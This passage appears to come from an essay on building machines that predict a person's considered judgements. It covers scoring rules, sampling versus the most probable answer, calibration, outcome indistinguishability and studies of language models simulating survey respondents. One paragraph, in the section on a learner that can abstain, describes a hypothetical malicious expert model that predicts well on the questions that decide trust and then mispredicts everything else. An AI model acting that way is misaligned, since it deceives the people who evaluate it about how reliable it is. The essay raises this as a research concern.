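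The logarithmic score solves the problem by awarding the logarithm of that probability instead. If p(a) is the true probability of answer a and q(a) the reported one, an honest report beats the report q on average by

Σₐ p(a) log[p(a) / q(a)].

This quantity, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if reporting the true probabilities is the only way to get the best average score. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and the simple rule is not. Average scores for four possible reports in the running example, using natural logarithms, are as follows:

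| Reported probabilities of A, B and C | Simple score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42, 0.38, 0.20 (honest) | 0.361 | −1.05 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.333 | −1.10 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.403 | −1.41 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.420 | −∞ |

On the logarithmic score, a report that exaggerates A's lead does worse than one that gives every answer equal probability. A report that gives A a probability of 1 does worst, because it assigns zero probability to the other answers, which the person writes in 58% of runs, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

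Other strictly proper rules exist, such as one based on squared errors, but the logarithmic score suits long answers especially well. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes it as the only strictly proper rule, apart from rescaled versions of itself, that is "local", meaning the score depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. (With only two possible answers, every rule is local, because one probability determines the other.) When an answer is a file of up to a gigabyte, nobody could list the probabilities of all the files the person did not write, and a local rule doesn't need that list. Logarithms also make it possible to score a long text piece by piece, because they turn the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces into a sum.

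Developers use this score in the first phase of training a language model. The model learns to approximate a full distribution over texts, but a user who asks a question usually receives a single sample.

### Why Christiano's predictor draws samples

A sample matches the person's answer less often than the mode does, and it contains less information than the full distribution. Christiano does not explain why Predict returns a sample anyway, but his design suggests a good reason. J has to stand in for the person 99 times out of 100, and only a sample can do that without changing how often each answer occurs.

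A judge who sees one answer to our question could try to guess whether the person or the predictor wrote it, when either is equally likely. If the predictor always returns the mode, A, the judge can guess "predictor" on seeing A and "person" otherwise, and will be right 79% of the time. If the predictor samples from the right probabilities, the judge can do no better than chance. The difference is easier to detect over many answers, since a hundred answers of A in a row would identify the predictor that returns the mode.

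This matters because the person consults J while reflecting. Suppose they are deciding whether to recommend a plan, and will recommend it only if J answers A to a smaller question. If J samples, they recommend the plan in 42% of runs and advise against it in 58%, just as they would if they had worked through the smaller question themselves. If J returns the mode, which is A, they recommend the plan every time, even though that is the less probable recommendation when J samples.

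The condition for reflective equilibrium, J = R[J], also requires J to return samples. If the person writes A in only 42% of runs, a J that always returns A cannot meet the condition. For the contrary person, who always contradicts J, requiring J to return the mode would rule out the only equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to the training questions, which the system samples from Predict's forecast of what J will have to answer. If it took the single most probable question instead, the person might spend day after day of training on the same problem. The log would then contain no answers to most of the questions that come up in use.

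A sample preserves the statistics of the person's answers, but that doesn't show that a machine should act on one. If C is a bad mistake, a machine that acts on a single sample will make it one time in five. Eikema and Aziz say explicitly that sampling from a model is a way to explore its distribution, not a decision rule.

The argument also assumes that Predict has the right probabilities, and present-day language models may well not. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examines about 1.1 million poems by 16 models and finds that they rely heavily on a few stock words, opening phrases and rhyme pairs, though each model also has a long tail of rarer material. Poems differ from considered judgements, but a model that relied on stock conclusions in the same way would return A more often than the person does. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) argues that a model must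 get the probabilities of all possible continuations right, as well as identify the most likely one, and reports that models have difficulty with this. Random draws from such a model would vary, but the frequency of each conclusion would not match the person's.

### When the answers are numbers

If the answers are numbers, a predictor could also return their mean. Suppose that the question is how much of a bequest to spend in the first year, and that A is 10%, B is 50% and C is all of it. The mean is

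0.42 × 10 + 0.38 × 50 + 0.20 × 100 = 43.2%.

The mean is 43.2%, but no run ends with the person recommending that figure. A mean can easily fall in a gap between the answers the person might give. It is still the number with the smallest average squared distance from the person's answer. The median, which here is 50%, minimizes the average absolute distance instead. The mode for the same person and question is 10%.

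An answer that no run would give can still be a good one. If the person is estimating how long a flight will take, and arithmetic slips scatter the estimates around some value, the mean estimate is probably more accurate than a typical run's. The bequest is different if the three answers belong to three plans. Perhaps A keeps most of the money as an endowment, while C pays for a hospital wing that costs the entire sum. Spending 43% would leave a much smaller endowment and no hospital wing. The person might have good arguments for either plan, but those arguments don't support doing some of each.

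Most conclusions are not numbers, so they have no mean. Somebody could write a compromise between A, B and C, but that would be a new proposal, and the person whose reflection is being predicted might never have come to accept it.

### Splitting an answer can change the mode

The mode depends on which answers count as the same. Suppose the files that conclude A come in two wordings, with probabilities of 0.22 and 0.20. If the predictor treats them as separate answers, B becomes the mode with 0.38, although nothing about the person has changed. If the predictor instead keeps A as one answer and merges B and C into "spend at least half", the merged answer becomes the mode, with a probability of 0.58 against A's 0.42.

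Elections won by the candidate with the most votes have the same problem, since two similar candidates can split their supporters and let a third win. A sample avoids this problem, because 42% of draws end in A however many wordings there are. The full distribution also avoids it, because anyone who considers the two wordings of A equivalent can add 0.22 and 0.20. But someone who knows only that B is the mode of the finer list cannot work out the mode of the coarser one.

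Taking the mode over whole files is much worse. Suppose the person could express A and B in 1,000 equally probable ways each, but always expresses C with the same stock reply, such as "I would need to know more". Each file for A then has a probability of 0.00042, while the one file for C has a probability of 0.20. The mode is therefore the file for C, even though C is the least probable conclusion.

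Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that such a reply can be the mode even when it is very rare. They imagine a perfect model of a collection of texts in which a small fraction ε consists of ten equally common pieces of junk. If there are 20 equally probable good texts, as there might be for the translation of a short sentence, a good text remains the mode as long as ε is below one third. If there are 2¹⁰⁰, their figure for the abstract of a scientific paper, ε has to be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. In the abstract example, junk would be the mode even if someone drawing samples saw it only once in a trillion draws.

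A person who writes up several days of reflection has at least as much freedom as someone writing an abstract, so if they would very occasionally give up and hand in a blank file, that file could easily be the most probable one. More training data would not help, because the model in this argument is already perfect. Sorting the files by conclusion before looking for the mode does help, but somebody has to decide how to sort them.

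### The most probable transcript is untypical

When the output is long, the most probable transcript can be unlike a typical run, even if everything can be worded in only one way. Suppose the predictor forecasts the whole transcript of a 100-step run. At each step, the person takes the usual turn with probability 0.9 and otherwise does something less usual, such as doubting a premise or phoning a friend. If the steps are independent, the most probable transcript has the usual turn at every step. But real runs have an average of ten unusual steps, with a standard deviation of three, and roughly three quarters of runs have between seven and thirteen.

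*The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of MacKay's textbook on information theory (2003), uses the same probabilities for strings of 100 symbols. It prints fifteen random strings, which all contain some of the rarer symbol, above the most probable string, which contains none. That string's probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 37,600. A particular string with ten of the rarer symbols is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are some 17 trillion such strings, and together they account for 13% of the total probability. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) points out that language models' samples, too, almost always come from a huge set of individually improbable texts.

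This matters when the unusual steps affect the outcome. Suppose a single unusual step is enough to make the person notice a flaw in the obvious answer. They then notice it in all but one run in 37,600. The most probable transcript is the run with no unusual steps, so it ends in a conclusion that the person would hardly ever reach.

The word "mode" can therefore refer to two quite different answers. Write P(t) for the probability of a transcript t, and f(t) for the final answer at the end of it. The mode of transcripts is the transcript with the largest P(t), and a predictor that uses it returns whatever answer that transcript ends with. The mode of final answers is the answer a with the largest total

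Σ P(t), summed over all transcripts with f(t) = a.

For a considered judgement, the relevant mode is the most probable final answer, since the judgement is what the person concludes and they can reach the same conclusion by different routes. A predictor can estimate this mode by sampling many transcripts and counting how often each final answer occurs.

Turning off the randomness in a language model does not reliably produce the most probable transcript or the most probable final answer. The model then picks the most probable next piece of text at each step, a method called greedy decoding. In an invented example, the first step is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. X has three equally probable endings, so each transcript that starts with X has a probability of 0.2. Y has only one ending, so its transcript has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with X and therefore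 misses the most probable transcript. If the two endings it doesn't pick after X reach the same conclusion as Y, it also misses the most probable final answer.

It is sometimes good to be untypical. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which the writer misspells each word with probability 0.1. A sample contains ten spelling mistakes on average, and the mode contains none. If the unusual steps in a reflection are slips like these, the most probable transcript is a cleaned-up version of what the person would write, but if they are second thoughts, it leaves out much of what makes reflection worth predicting. We can't tell which they are from the probabilities alone.

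### What happened in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation met these problems in practice. A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and developers had long assumed that the most probable one was the right output. Finding it exactly seemed infeasible, so they used beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial translations and extends them one word at a time.

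Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed an exact search for the mode, a model's most probable translation. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could drop any partial translation that had become less probable than a complete one it had already found. For 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences they tested, the most probable German translation was empty. For sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or parts of words), it was almost always empty. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while ordinary beam search scored 30.3. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model was seriously flawed, and that beam search gave decent translations only because it so often failed to find the mode.

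Eikema and Aziz thought that much of the problem came from using the mode. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence. The draws resembled human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search results differed more. Empty translations were rare, appearing about 1.2 times in 1,000 draws for the sentences that produced any. The probability was also spread across a very large number of translations. On Sinhala and Nepali texts unlike the training data, 1,000 draws covered less than 1% of the total probability on average, and for more than half of the sentences no two draws were the same. Eikema and Aziz argue that under these conditions, the most probable translation is essentially arbitrary.

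In their results, one random draw per sentence never scored higher on average than beam search, and usually scored lower. A rule that compared many draws with one another, which uses the distribution as a whole, worked about as well as beam search.

Later work has mostly supported their suspicion of the mode. Yoshida and colleagues ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, and found that the mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained further to follow instructions. Most of the prompts that gave the original model a non-empty mode were factual questions with one right answer, as one would expect if empty modes come from having many acceptable answers. They also searched a translation model for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens. These outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant once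 the length was sufficient for a full sentence. The mode may therefore be quite usable once one excludes degenerate answers, at least for short texts.

The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) also reports that modes can be bad because the most probable text has so little probability that small estimation errors determine which text ranks first. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, because even a perfect model can have a blank file as its mode, and errors can give an imperfect model almost any text as its mode.

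The most recent evidence concerns questions with a correct answer. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested open models with up to eight billion parameters on benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and programming. The models were often more accurate on questions where they gave their response a high probability. But among several responses to the same question, the more probable ones were no more likely to be correct on average, except on a mathematics benchmark.

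Zenn and Geiping also compared two ways of voting on the final answers when a model answers the same question several times. Giving each response one vote mostly worked better than weighting it by its probability. Equal votes estimate the mode of the final answers, while weighting counts probability twice, because more probable transcripts already appear more often in the sample. The models were small by current standards, and the finding is about correctness. It supports counting final answers instead of searching for the best transcript, but it gives no reason to think that the most common conclusion about a contested moral question is right.

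### What the full distribution leaves undecided

Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024) argue in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* that, for some purposes, a model should be judged against the full distribution of human responses rather than a single correct answer. Predicting a considered judgement seems to be one of those purposes, but someone first has to sort the possible files into categories.

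Sorting files by their conclusions requires judgement. A file might end with the conclusion "A, unless the hospital is about to close", which could go under A or in its own category. If the categories are broad, the 0.42 for A may include runs that reach the same recommendation for incompatible reasons. If they are narrow, the reader may not notice in a long list of small probabilities that two fifths of the runs agree. It seems better to make the categories too narrow than too broad, because a reader can add probabilities together but can't split the probability of a broad category. The report would then have to include the reasons in each category so that the reader can judge which categories to combine.

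The experiment by Franke and colleagues shows how much can depend on such choices even in a tiny problem. In one part, people chose one of four words to describe an object so that a partner could pick it out from three. The researchers sorted the words into the one that fitted only that object, one that also fitted another, and those that were false. They compared the choices of 302 people with predictions from GPT-3.5, an early language model now long out of date. The model's predictions varied across 100 versions of the game in ways that the human choices did not. Some methods of combining the versions fitted the human data and others failed. A better model might vary less, but somebody would still have to choose how to combine the versions, just as somebody has to choose the setup weights.

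A machine given a full distribution also needs a rule for acting on it, because it can't spend 10%, 50% and 100% of the same bequest. If it picks the most probable answer, it is back to using the mode, and the choice of categories may have settled the outcome. Drawing one answer at random is the same as using a sample, with one chance in five of spending everything.

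## Training and testing a predictor of distributions

The comparison of outputs assumed a predictor that already had the exact distribution of answers. A real predictor would have to learn it from records of people reflecting, and each record ends in a single answer.

### Learning probabilities from single runs

A single run is weak evidence about how probable each conclusion was. If a person concludes A, the probability of A might have been 0.99 or 0.05. The predictor therefore has to pool data from many questions and many people. Training adjusts it to get the best average logarithmic score over all the recorded runs. It does best by giving each answer a probability equal to that answer's frequency among cases the predictor can't distinguish. If it can't distinguish 1,000 cases and 420 of them end in A, it will give A a probability of 0.42 in all of them.

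Two different populations could produce that log: one in which each person would conclude A in 42% of runs, and one in which 42% of people would always conclude A and the rest never would. If people join the log at random and each reflects once, every new entry has a 42% chance of being A in either case. The two logs are statistically identical however long they get, so the predictor cannot learn from them whether 0.42 reflects chance in each person's reflection or missing information about which people conclude A.

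A second run from each person would help, as it did for the kidneys and lotteries. Two runs by the same person would agree 51% of the time on whether the answer is A in the first population, and always in the second. Repeated runs therefore show how much of the spread is due to chance on average, but not the probability for any particular person. After a week-long reflection, a person's second run would also hardly be independent of the first.

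### What calibration can show

A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies. Of all the cases in which it gave an answer a probability of 0.42, about 42% should end in that answer. One can check this by counting how many do. With 1,000 such cases, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the count would reveal a true frequency of 50% but would not distinguish 43% from 42%. At three days per reflection, 1,000 cases would take one person more than eight years. In Christiano's scheme, about one incoming question in two hundred adds an answer to the log, so collecting 1,000 cases would require about 200,000 questions.

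A predictor can also be calibrated while containing almost no information about individuals. One that gives A a probability of 0.42 for everybody is perfectly calibrated in both of the populations above. In the second, a predictor with more information could give every person a correct 0 or 1 and also be calibrated. It would do better under a scoring rule, with an average squared error of 0 against 0.244 for the first predictor. But someone who has only the first predictor and its error of 0.244 can't tell whether any predictor could do better.

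Checking smaller groups makes the test harder. In the running example, always predicting 0.42 for A is right for the log as a whole, but A's frequency is 0.60 among people who saw the arguments in order 1 and 0.24 among those who saw them in order 2. *Multi-calibration* requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group on some list, so this constant prediction would fail if the list included the two orders. A longer list brings the test closer to the individual question, but no list can settle it, because A's frequency in a group with a single run is either 0 or 1.

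### What the probability of a single conclusion means

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what an individual probability can mean when the event happens only once, such as a patient surviving for five years. It could be how often the event happens among people of the same type. But if the predictor has each person's genome or browsing history, no two people are of the same type. Alternatively, we can suppose that Nature assigns each person a probability and then draws the outcome. We cannot recover these probabilities from observations, or even tell whether they are all 0 or 1.

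Dwork and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker, which resembles the judge who tries to guess whether the person or the predictor wrote an answer. Let oᵢ be the real outcome for individual i, and let õᵢ be an outcome drawn from the predictor's probability for i. A test T looks at an individual and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* if, for every test in some chosen class,

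|Pr[T(i, oᵢ) = 1] − Pr[T(i, õᵢ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

In other words, no test in the class reacts noticeably differently to real outcomes than to simulated ones.

How demanding this is depends on what the tests can use. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits survival predictions:

1. The board sees only patients and outcomes.
2. It also sees the predicted probability for each of those patients.
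3. It can query the predictor about any other patient, real or invented.
4. It can read the predictor's code.

The second level is essentially equivalent to multi-calibration. At the first two levels, a predictor exists whose size grows only in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/ε², however complicated Nature is. At the third level, the required size can grow far faster. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem, no fixed polynomial in 1/ε and the amount of computation the tests use gives a predictor enough computation in every case.

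The person met the arguments in only one order, so an auditor who sees just the log can check only the forecast for that order. With query access to the predictor, the auditor can also get a forecast for the other order and check whether the two forecasts make sense together.

But a predictor can pass every test and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose half of the people in the log would always conclude A, the other half would always conclude B, and no feasible computation can distinguish the two groups from their records. A predictor that gives everyone 50% would pass every feasible test while being wrong about every person. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be incorrect in ways that efficient inspection cannot detect. An audit could therefore show that 50% is a defensible forecast on the available evidence, but not that a person's reflection could really end in either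 conclusion.

### A learner that can abstain

Jessica Taylor considered how close to the right distribution a learner could get. Her learner has K "experts", which are candidate models of the person and need not be trustworthy. For each question it returns either a distribution over answers or "I don't know", and it sees the person's real answer only after returning "I don't know". Roughly, it abstains when the experts that still look credible disagree, and the real answer then counts against those that gave it a low probability.

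Suppose one expert is correct, in the sense that its probabilities for what the person is like are the right ones to start from. Then, with high probability, every distribution Q that the learner returns is close to the distribution P that this expert would give after seeing the same data:

Σₐ |Q(a) − P(a)| < ε.

The learner abstains about K/ε² times in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. The ε is squared because it takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε. Taylor would search for questions that make the learner abstain until none are left, and then freeze the learner. Otherwise the predicted person would keep changing as the learner learnt.

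In the running example, moving two percentage points from A to B would produce a tie and change the sum above by 0.04, so ε must be no larger than 0.04 to be sure of getting the mode right. With 1,000 experts, K/ε² is 625,000. At three days each, that many answers would take more than five thousand years of reflection. This is a bound, and a real learner might need fewer answers, but nobody should expect to settle near-ties between conclusions just by collecting more answers.

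Even where the guarantee holds, it compares the learner with the best expert, not with the person. If the expert does not know Bob's favourite colour, the learner may spread its probabilities as widely as the expert does.

Taylor also reports Christiano's suggestion for avoiding rare but terrible predictions. The learner takes the lowest probability that any credible expert gives to each answer, then rescales these to add up to 1. Suppose one expert gives A, B and a disastrous answer D probabilities of 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The combined forecast is about 0.579, 0.420 and 0.001. No answer gets more than about 1.05 times the probability that either expert gave it, so D's probability is at most slightly too high, whichever expert is correct.

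In a later note on the same post, Taylor called the basic picture "actually pretty sketchy". Besides raising doubts about the amount of data, she pointed out that the argument assumes experts that use their evidence perfectly, which no reasoner with limited computing power does. A malicious expert could concentrate its computing power on one set of questions and predict those very well. If those questions decide which experts remain credible, the honest ones drop out, and the malicious one can then mispredict everything else. Taylor did not know what kind of analysis could restore the result, so for now the guarantee is best read as something one would like to prove.

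### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Around the same time, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to collect the data in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They hoped to replace most of the slow judgements, which are expensive to collect, with quick ones. If people often keep their first guess after thinking further, an algorithm might learn when they do, and would need only a few slow judgements to correct the other guesses.

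Ought, which ran the project with Evans, explains the purpose of the predictions on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments*. It wanted systems that stay calibrated in unfamiliar situations, so that they can recognise these situations and either ask a human or do something known to be safe. It also saw the task as practice for "distillation", which means training a fast system to imitate the answers of a slower, more capable process that includes humans.

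More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgements on two kinds of question. In the "Fermi" task, they estimated without looking anything up which of two quantities was larger (for example, the driving distance from London to Amsterdam or 371 miles). In the other task, they could search the web while judging whether a politician's statement was true. For the Fermi questions, they gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it over the next 60 seconds and again over another 180. For the political statements, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

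The algorithms had to predict the final probability that a particular person gave. Evans and colleagues measured the mean squared error, so lower figures are better:

| Prediction method | Fermi | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Regression on other people's judgements | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| The same, with about 97% of slow judgements hidden | 0.114 | 0.127 |

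Quick judgements carried some information about slow ones, since the regression kept more than half of its advantage over always predicting 50% when nearly all the slow judgements were withheld. But the advantage was small to begin with, and the regression used neither the text of the question nor the identity of the person. It therefore could not make a useful prediction about a question that nobody had answered yet, which is the case that matters for a machine acting on predicted reflection. Algorithms designed to learn about individual people did worse.

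The second row of the table shows that a predictor that always returned the correct answer did considerably worse than one that always returned 50%, because the volunteers were often unsure or wrong. Even on questions of fact, the correct answer can be a poor prediction of what a person would conclude.

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset had failed as a test. Slow judgements were only slightly more accurate than quick ones. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, partly because half of the participants answered five questions or fewer. The dataset also had too few questions for the algorithms of the time to learn from their wording. The researchers recommended using tasks on which more work keeps improving the answer, and collecting answers richer than a single probability. The project also used squared error, which rewards a good forecast of the average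 response, so it would not have shown whether an algorithm had predicted the distribution correctly.

### Language models as predictors of individuals

Language models have removed one of those obstacles, because they can use the wording of a question and long descriptions of a person. The most detailed test is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then filled in surveys and played economic games for money, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 receives what a participant said and has to answer as that person would. For questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the results were as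 follows:

| Basis of the prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting answers from demographic details was hardly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using people's own accounts of themselves closed about two thirds of the remaining gap to how consistently they answered on the retest. Much of the interview wasn't needed, since the model still matched 67.1% of the answers with a random 80% of the transcript removed. In the economic games, however, more information about the participants didn't improve predictions, and no prompted simulation predicted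 their choices more closely than the average choice did.

An earlier version of this work became known for its 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers, not the share of answers that matched. By the same measure, the combined simulation would now score 92%, but a random guess would score 44%.

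A predictor's accuracy can also exceed the retest figure. A second answer from the same person is in effect a sample from their distribution of answers, and the mode of that distribution matches at least as often as a sample does. The mode's success rate can be as high as the square root of the rate at which two answers agree. If the two sets of answers were independent draws from unchanging distributions, a predictor that knew everybody's mode would match between 79.5% and 89% of answers. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of a predictor of distributions, because always returning the mode maximises it.

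"Digital twin" datasets, which record enough about real people to simulate them one by one, show what then happens to the spread. For Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions over several weeks, and later repeated 88 of them. Simulations with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, reached an accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for the participants' own repeated answers and 59.2% for random guessing. (For numerical answers, this measure gives partial credit for being close.)

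The twins gave nearly unanimous answers to some questions that divided the participants. About 45% of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, compared with only 4% of the twins. All the twins chose the safer of two lotteries, while the participants were split. Toubia and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may reflect more trust in doctors than people have, and that the models fail to reproduce some human departures from textbook rationality.

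The way the twins produced their answers may have contributed. The main simulations ran with the model's randomness turned off, so each twin gave roughly its most probable answer. If everyone in a population would accept the vaccine with probability 0.55, a perfect simulation of that kind would have all of them accept it. Turning the randomness on changed the overall accuracy by only half a percentage point, but we can infer little about the spread from that.

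### Predicting how a group divides

In other tests, the model predicts the whole distribution directly. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets on moral dilemmas, economic choices, opinions and personality, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model receives a question and a description of the group that answered it, and predicts the share of the group that chose each option.

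The score uses *total variation distance* (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If P is the human distribution, Q the prediction and U an equal split between all options, the score is

100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a prediction of an equal split scores 0. In practice the benchmark divides by the average of TVD(P, U) over a dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people split equally. In the running example, the formula without averaging gives 40 to a forecast of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 for A, B and C, and −335 to a forecast that puts all the probability on A.

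The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting an equal split. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose steadily with model size, so newer ones may well do better. Letting a model reason at length before answering made no useful difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.5. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberate reasoning is poorly suited to predicting quick, intuitive answers. If so, it might help more with considered judgements, but nobody has data to test that.

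The models were also worse at predicting specific groups than whole populations, especially groups defined by religious practice or politics. This fits Franke and colleagues' conclusion from their word game that language models at best predict human behaviour in the aggregate.

SimBench measures how people differ from one another, so a high score would not show how well a predictor captures differences between runs of one person's reflection.

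### Why preference tuning narrows the distribution

After the first phase of a language model's training, developers tune it to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. A common method rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. If p(a) is the original probability of an answer, r(a) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best result is a distribution in which

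q(a) is proportional to p(a) · e^(r(a)/β).

Suppose the original model gives conclusions A, B and C the right probabilities of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20. Raters slightly prefer A, so it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. With β at 0.5, A's probability rises to 0.84, while B's falls to 0.10 and C's to 0.05. A weaker penalty would push A's probability closer to 1. The raters may have had good reasons to prefer A, but the model no longer gives the right probabilities for what the person would conclude.

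The two phases also penalize different mistakes. The logarithmic score in the first phase pushes a model to cover every answer that people write. The second phase penalizes the model for producing answers that earn little reward, but hardly penalizes it for leaving out a reasonable alternative.

The narrowing can be nearly complete. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), a separate project from the interview study, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu ran 14 psychology experiments on GPT-3.5 about a thousand times each, with the randomness at its normal setting. In six of them, the model gave practically the same answer every time. It described itself as politically conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when the options came in reverse order. A user who saw only the first set of runs would have mistaken an effect of option order for a stable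 political view.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect more systematically by comparing 13 models before and after tuning. They used normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone in a group agrees and 1 when the group splits equally. Where people largely agreed, tuning improved the SimBench score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss above that, which is where the running example falls, at 0.96. On average, tuning gained 6.5 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute mainly to better instruction-following, and lost 1.7 points by narrowing the models' outputs. Tuning therefore helps on typical survey questions but hurts on evenly divided ones, where a distribution is most needed.

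Raising the temperature flattens the distribution but cannot restore its original shape. This setting, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. In the example, restoring the original ratio of A to B would take a temperature of about 21, at which B and C would be almost equally probable.

Hu and colleagues found that tuned models predicted groups substantially and consistently better when they stated their probabilities, as in "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%", than when the researchers read off the probability of each option as the model's next word. A tuned model can evidently retain information about disagreement that its choice of answer does not show. But the tuned models in the comparison above were already stating their probabilities, so this method does not remove all of the loss on divided questions. It also requires somebody to list the possible answers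 before the reflection takes place.

Training on human choices is another option, with mixed results so far. Centaur, a version of the Llama model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, kept more of the spread in human answers than the ordinary tuned Llama, but it scored 8.5 on SimBench, while the tuned Llama scored 16.6. In the interview study, simulations from demographic details had 70% of the participants' standard deviation. Simulations from interviews and surveys together had 87%, and the smaller model trained on other participants' answers reduced such distortions further. In the economic games, however, the same trained model gave nearly everyone the same answer, though its average error was lower than that of the other simulations.

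### Restarting the reasoning partway through

When a language model writes out its reasoning, a researcher can easily restart the reasoning from any step to see where else it might have led, which is impossible with a person. The researcher cuts the text after that step, has the model continue from there 100 times, and counts the final answers. Repeating this at every step shows how the probability of each conclusion changed, and a sudden jump marks a point where runs diverge.

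The spread can also be divided between steps. Let Pₜ be the probability, after step t, that the reflection will end in A. Pₜ equals the average of Pₜ₊₁ over everything that might happen in the next step, so the total spread at the start, P₀(1 − P₀), is the sum over all steps of the average squared change from Pₜ to Pₜ₊₁.

In an invented example, a model simulates the person with the bequest, and P₀ is 0.42. At one point the simulated person decides whether the money ought to last for generations. In half of the runs they decide that it should, and the probability of A rises to 0.84, while in the other half they decide that it need not, and the probability falls to zero. The average squared change is 0.42², or about 0.176, out of a total spread of 0.244, so this decision accounts for 72% of the variation in the final answer.

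This is much more useful than knowing only the 0.42, because somebody could ask the person about that particular decision, which takes far less time than a full reflection. The method takes a lot of computation, since a text of 100 steps with 100 continuations from each requires 10,000 runs, and each estimate still has a standard error of up to five percentage points. A greater worry is that the divergence exists only in the model. Its written reasoning may not determine its answer, tuning may have closed off routes that a person would take, and the person might never have thought of the question about generations. Researchers could test this by giving some people a reflection that took one route at that point and others a reflection that took the other, then checking whether their conclusions differ as the model's do. Evans and colleagues suggested recording the individual steps people take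 as they deliberate, and such records would give the model better examples to learn from.

### From survey answers to long reflection

All the human answers in these tests took seconds or minutes. The longest in the project on slow judgements took eight minutes, and most survey questions take much less. Predicting these answers well is weak evidence that a model can predict what people would conclude after a week of thought, because the tasks differ in kind.

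In the interview study, participants directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions during the interview, and the model had some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions that they study full time, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work. But an interview cannot record how a person would respond to a book they have not read or an objection they have not heard. To predict that, a model has to forecast the person's reflection, and a model that predicts someone's current opinions accurately might be worse at this if it treats those opinions as fixed.

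We also have nothing to check the forecast against. Park, Zou and their colleagues got a second answer from every participant by retesting them, but a week-long reflection yields at most one answer. We can't get even one from a reflection that uses Christiano's oracle, because the oracle won't exist until somebody builds the predictor.

A partial test would be to train a predictor on reflections of up to an hour and test it on reflections that last a day, then train it on reflections that last days and test it on ones that last weeks. If it stayed well calibrated at each stage, the developers would have some reason to trust it on reflections one stage longer. If it became overconfident as the reflections grew longer, they would at least know to make its predictions for longer reflections less confident.

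## Predicting the answers to many linked questions

The tests described so far score a predictor on one answer at a time. But a machine that acts on considered judgements would need many of them, and a person who reflects with Christiano's oracle may ask it dozens of sub-questions before answering the main one. A predictor can give the right probabilities for each question and still return answers that are inconsistent with each other.

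### Separate answers that contradict each other

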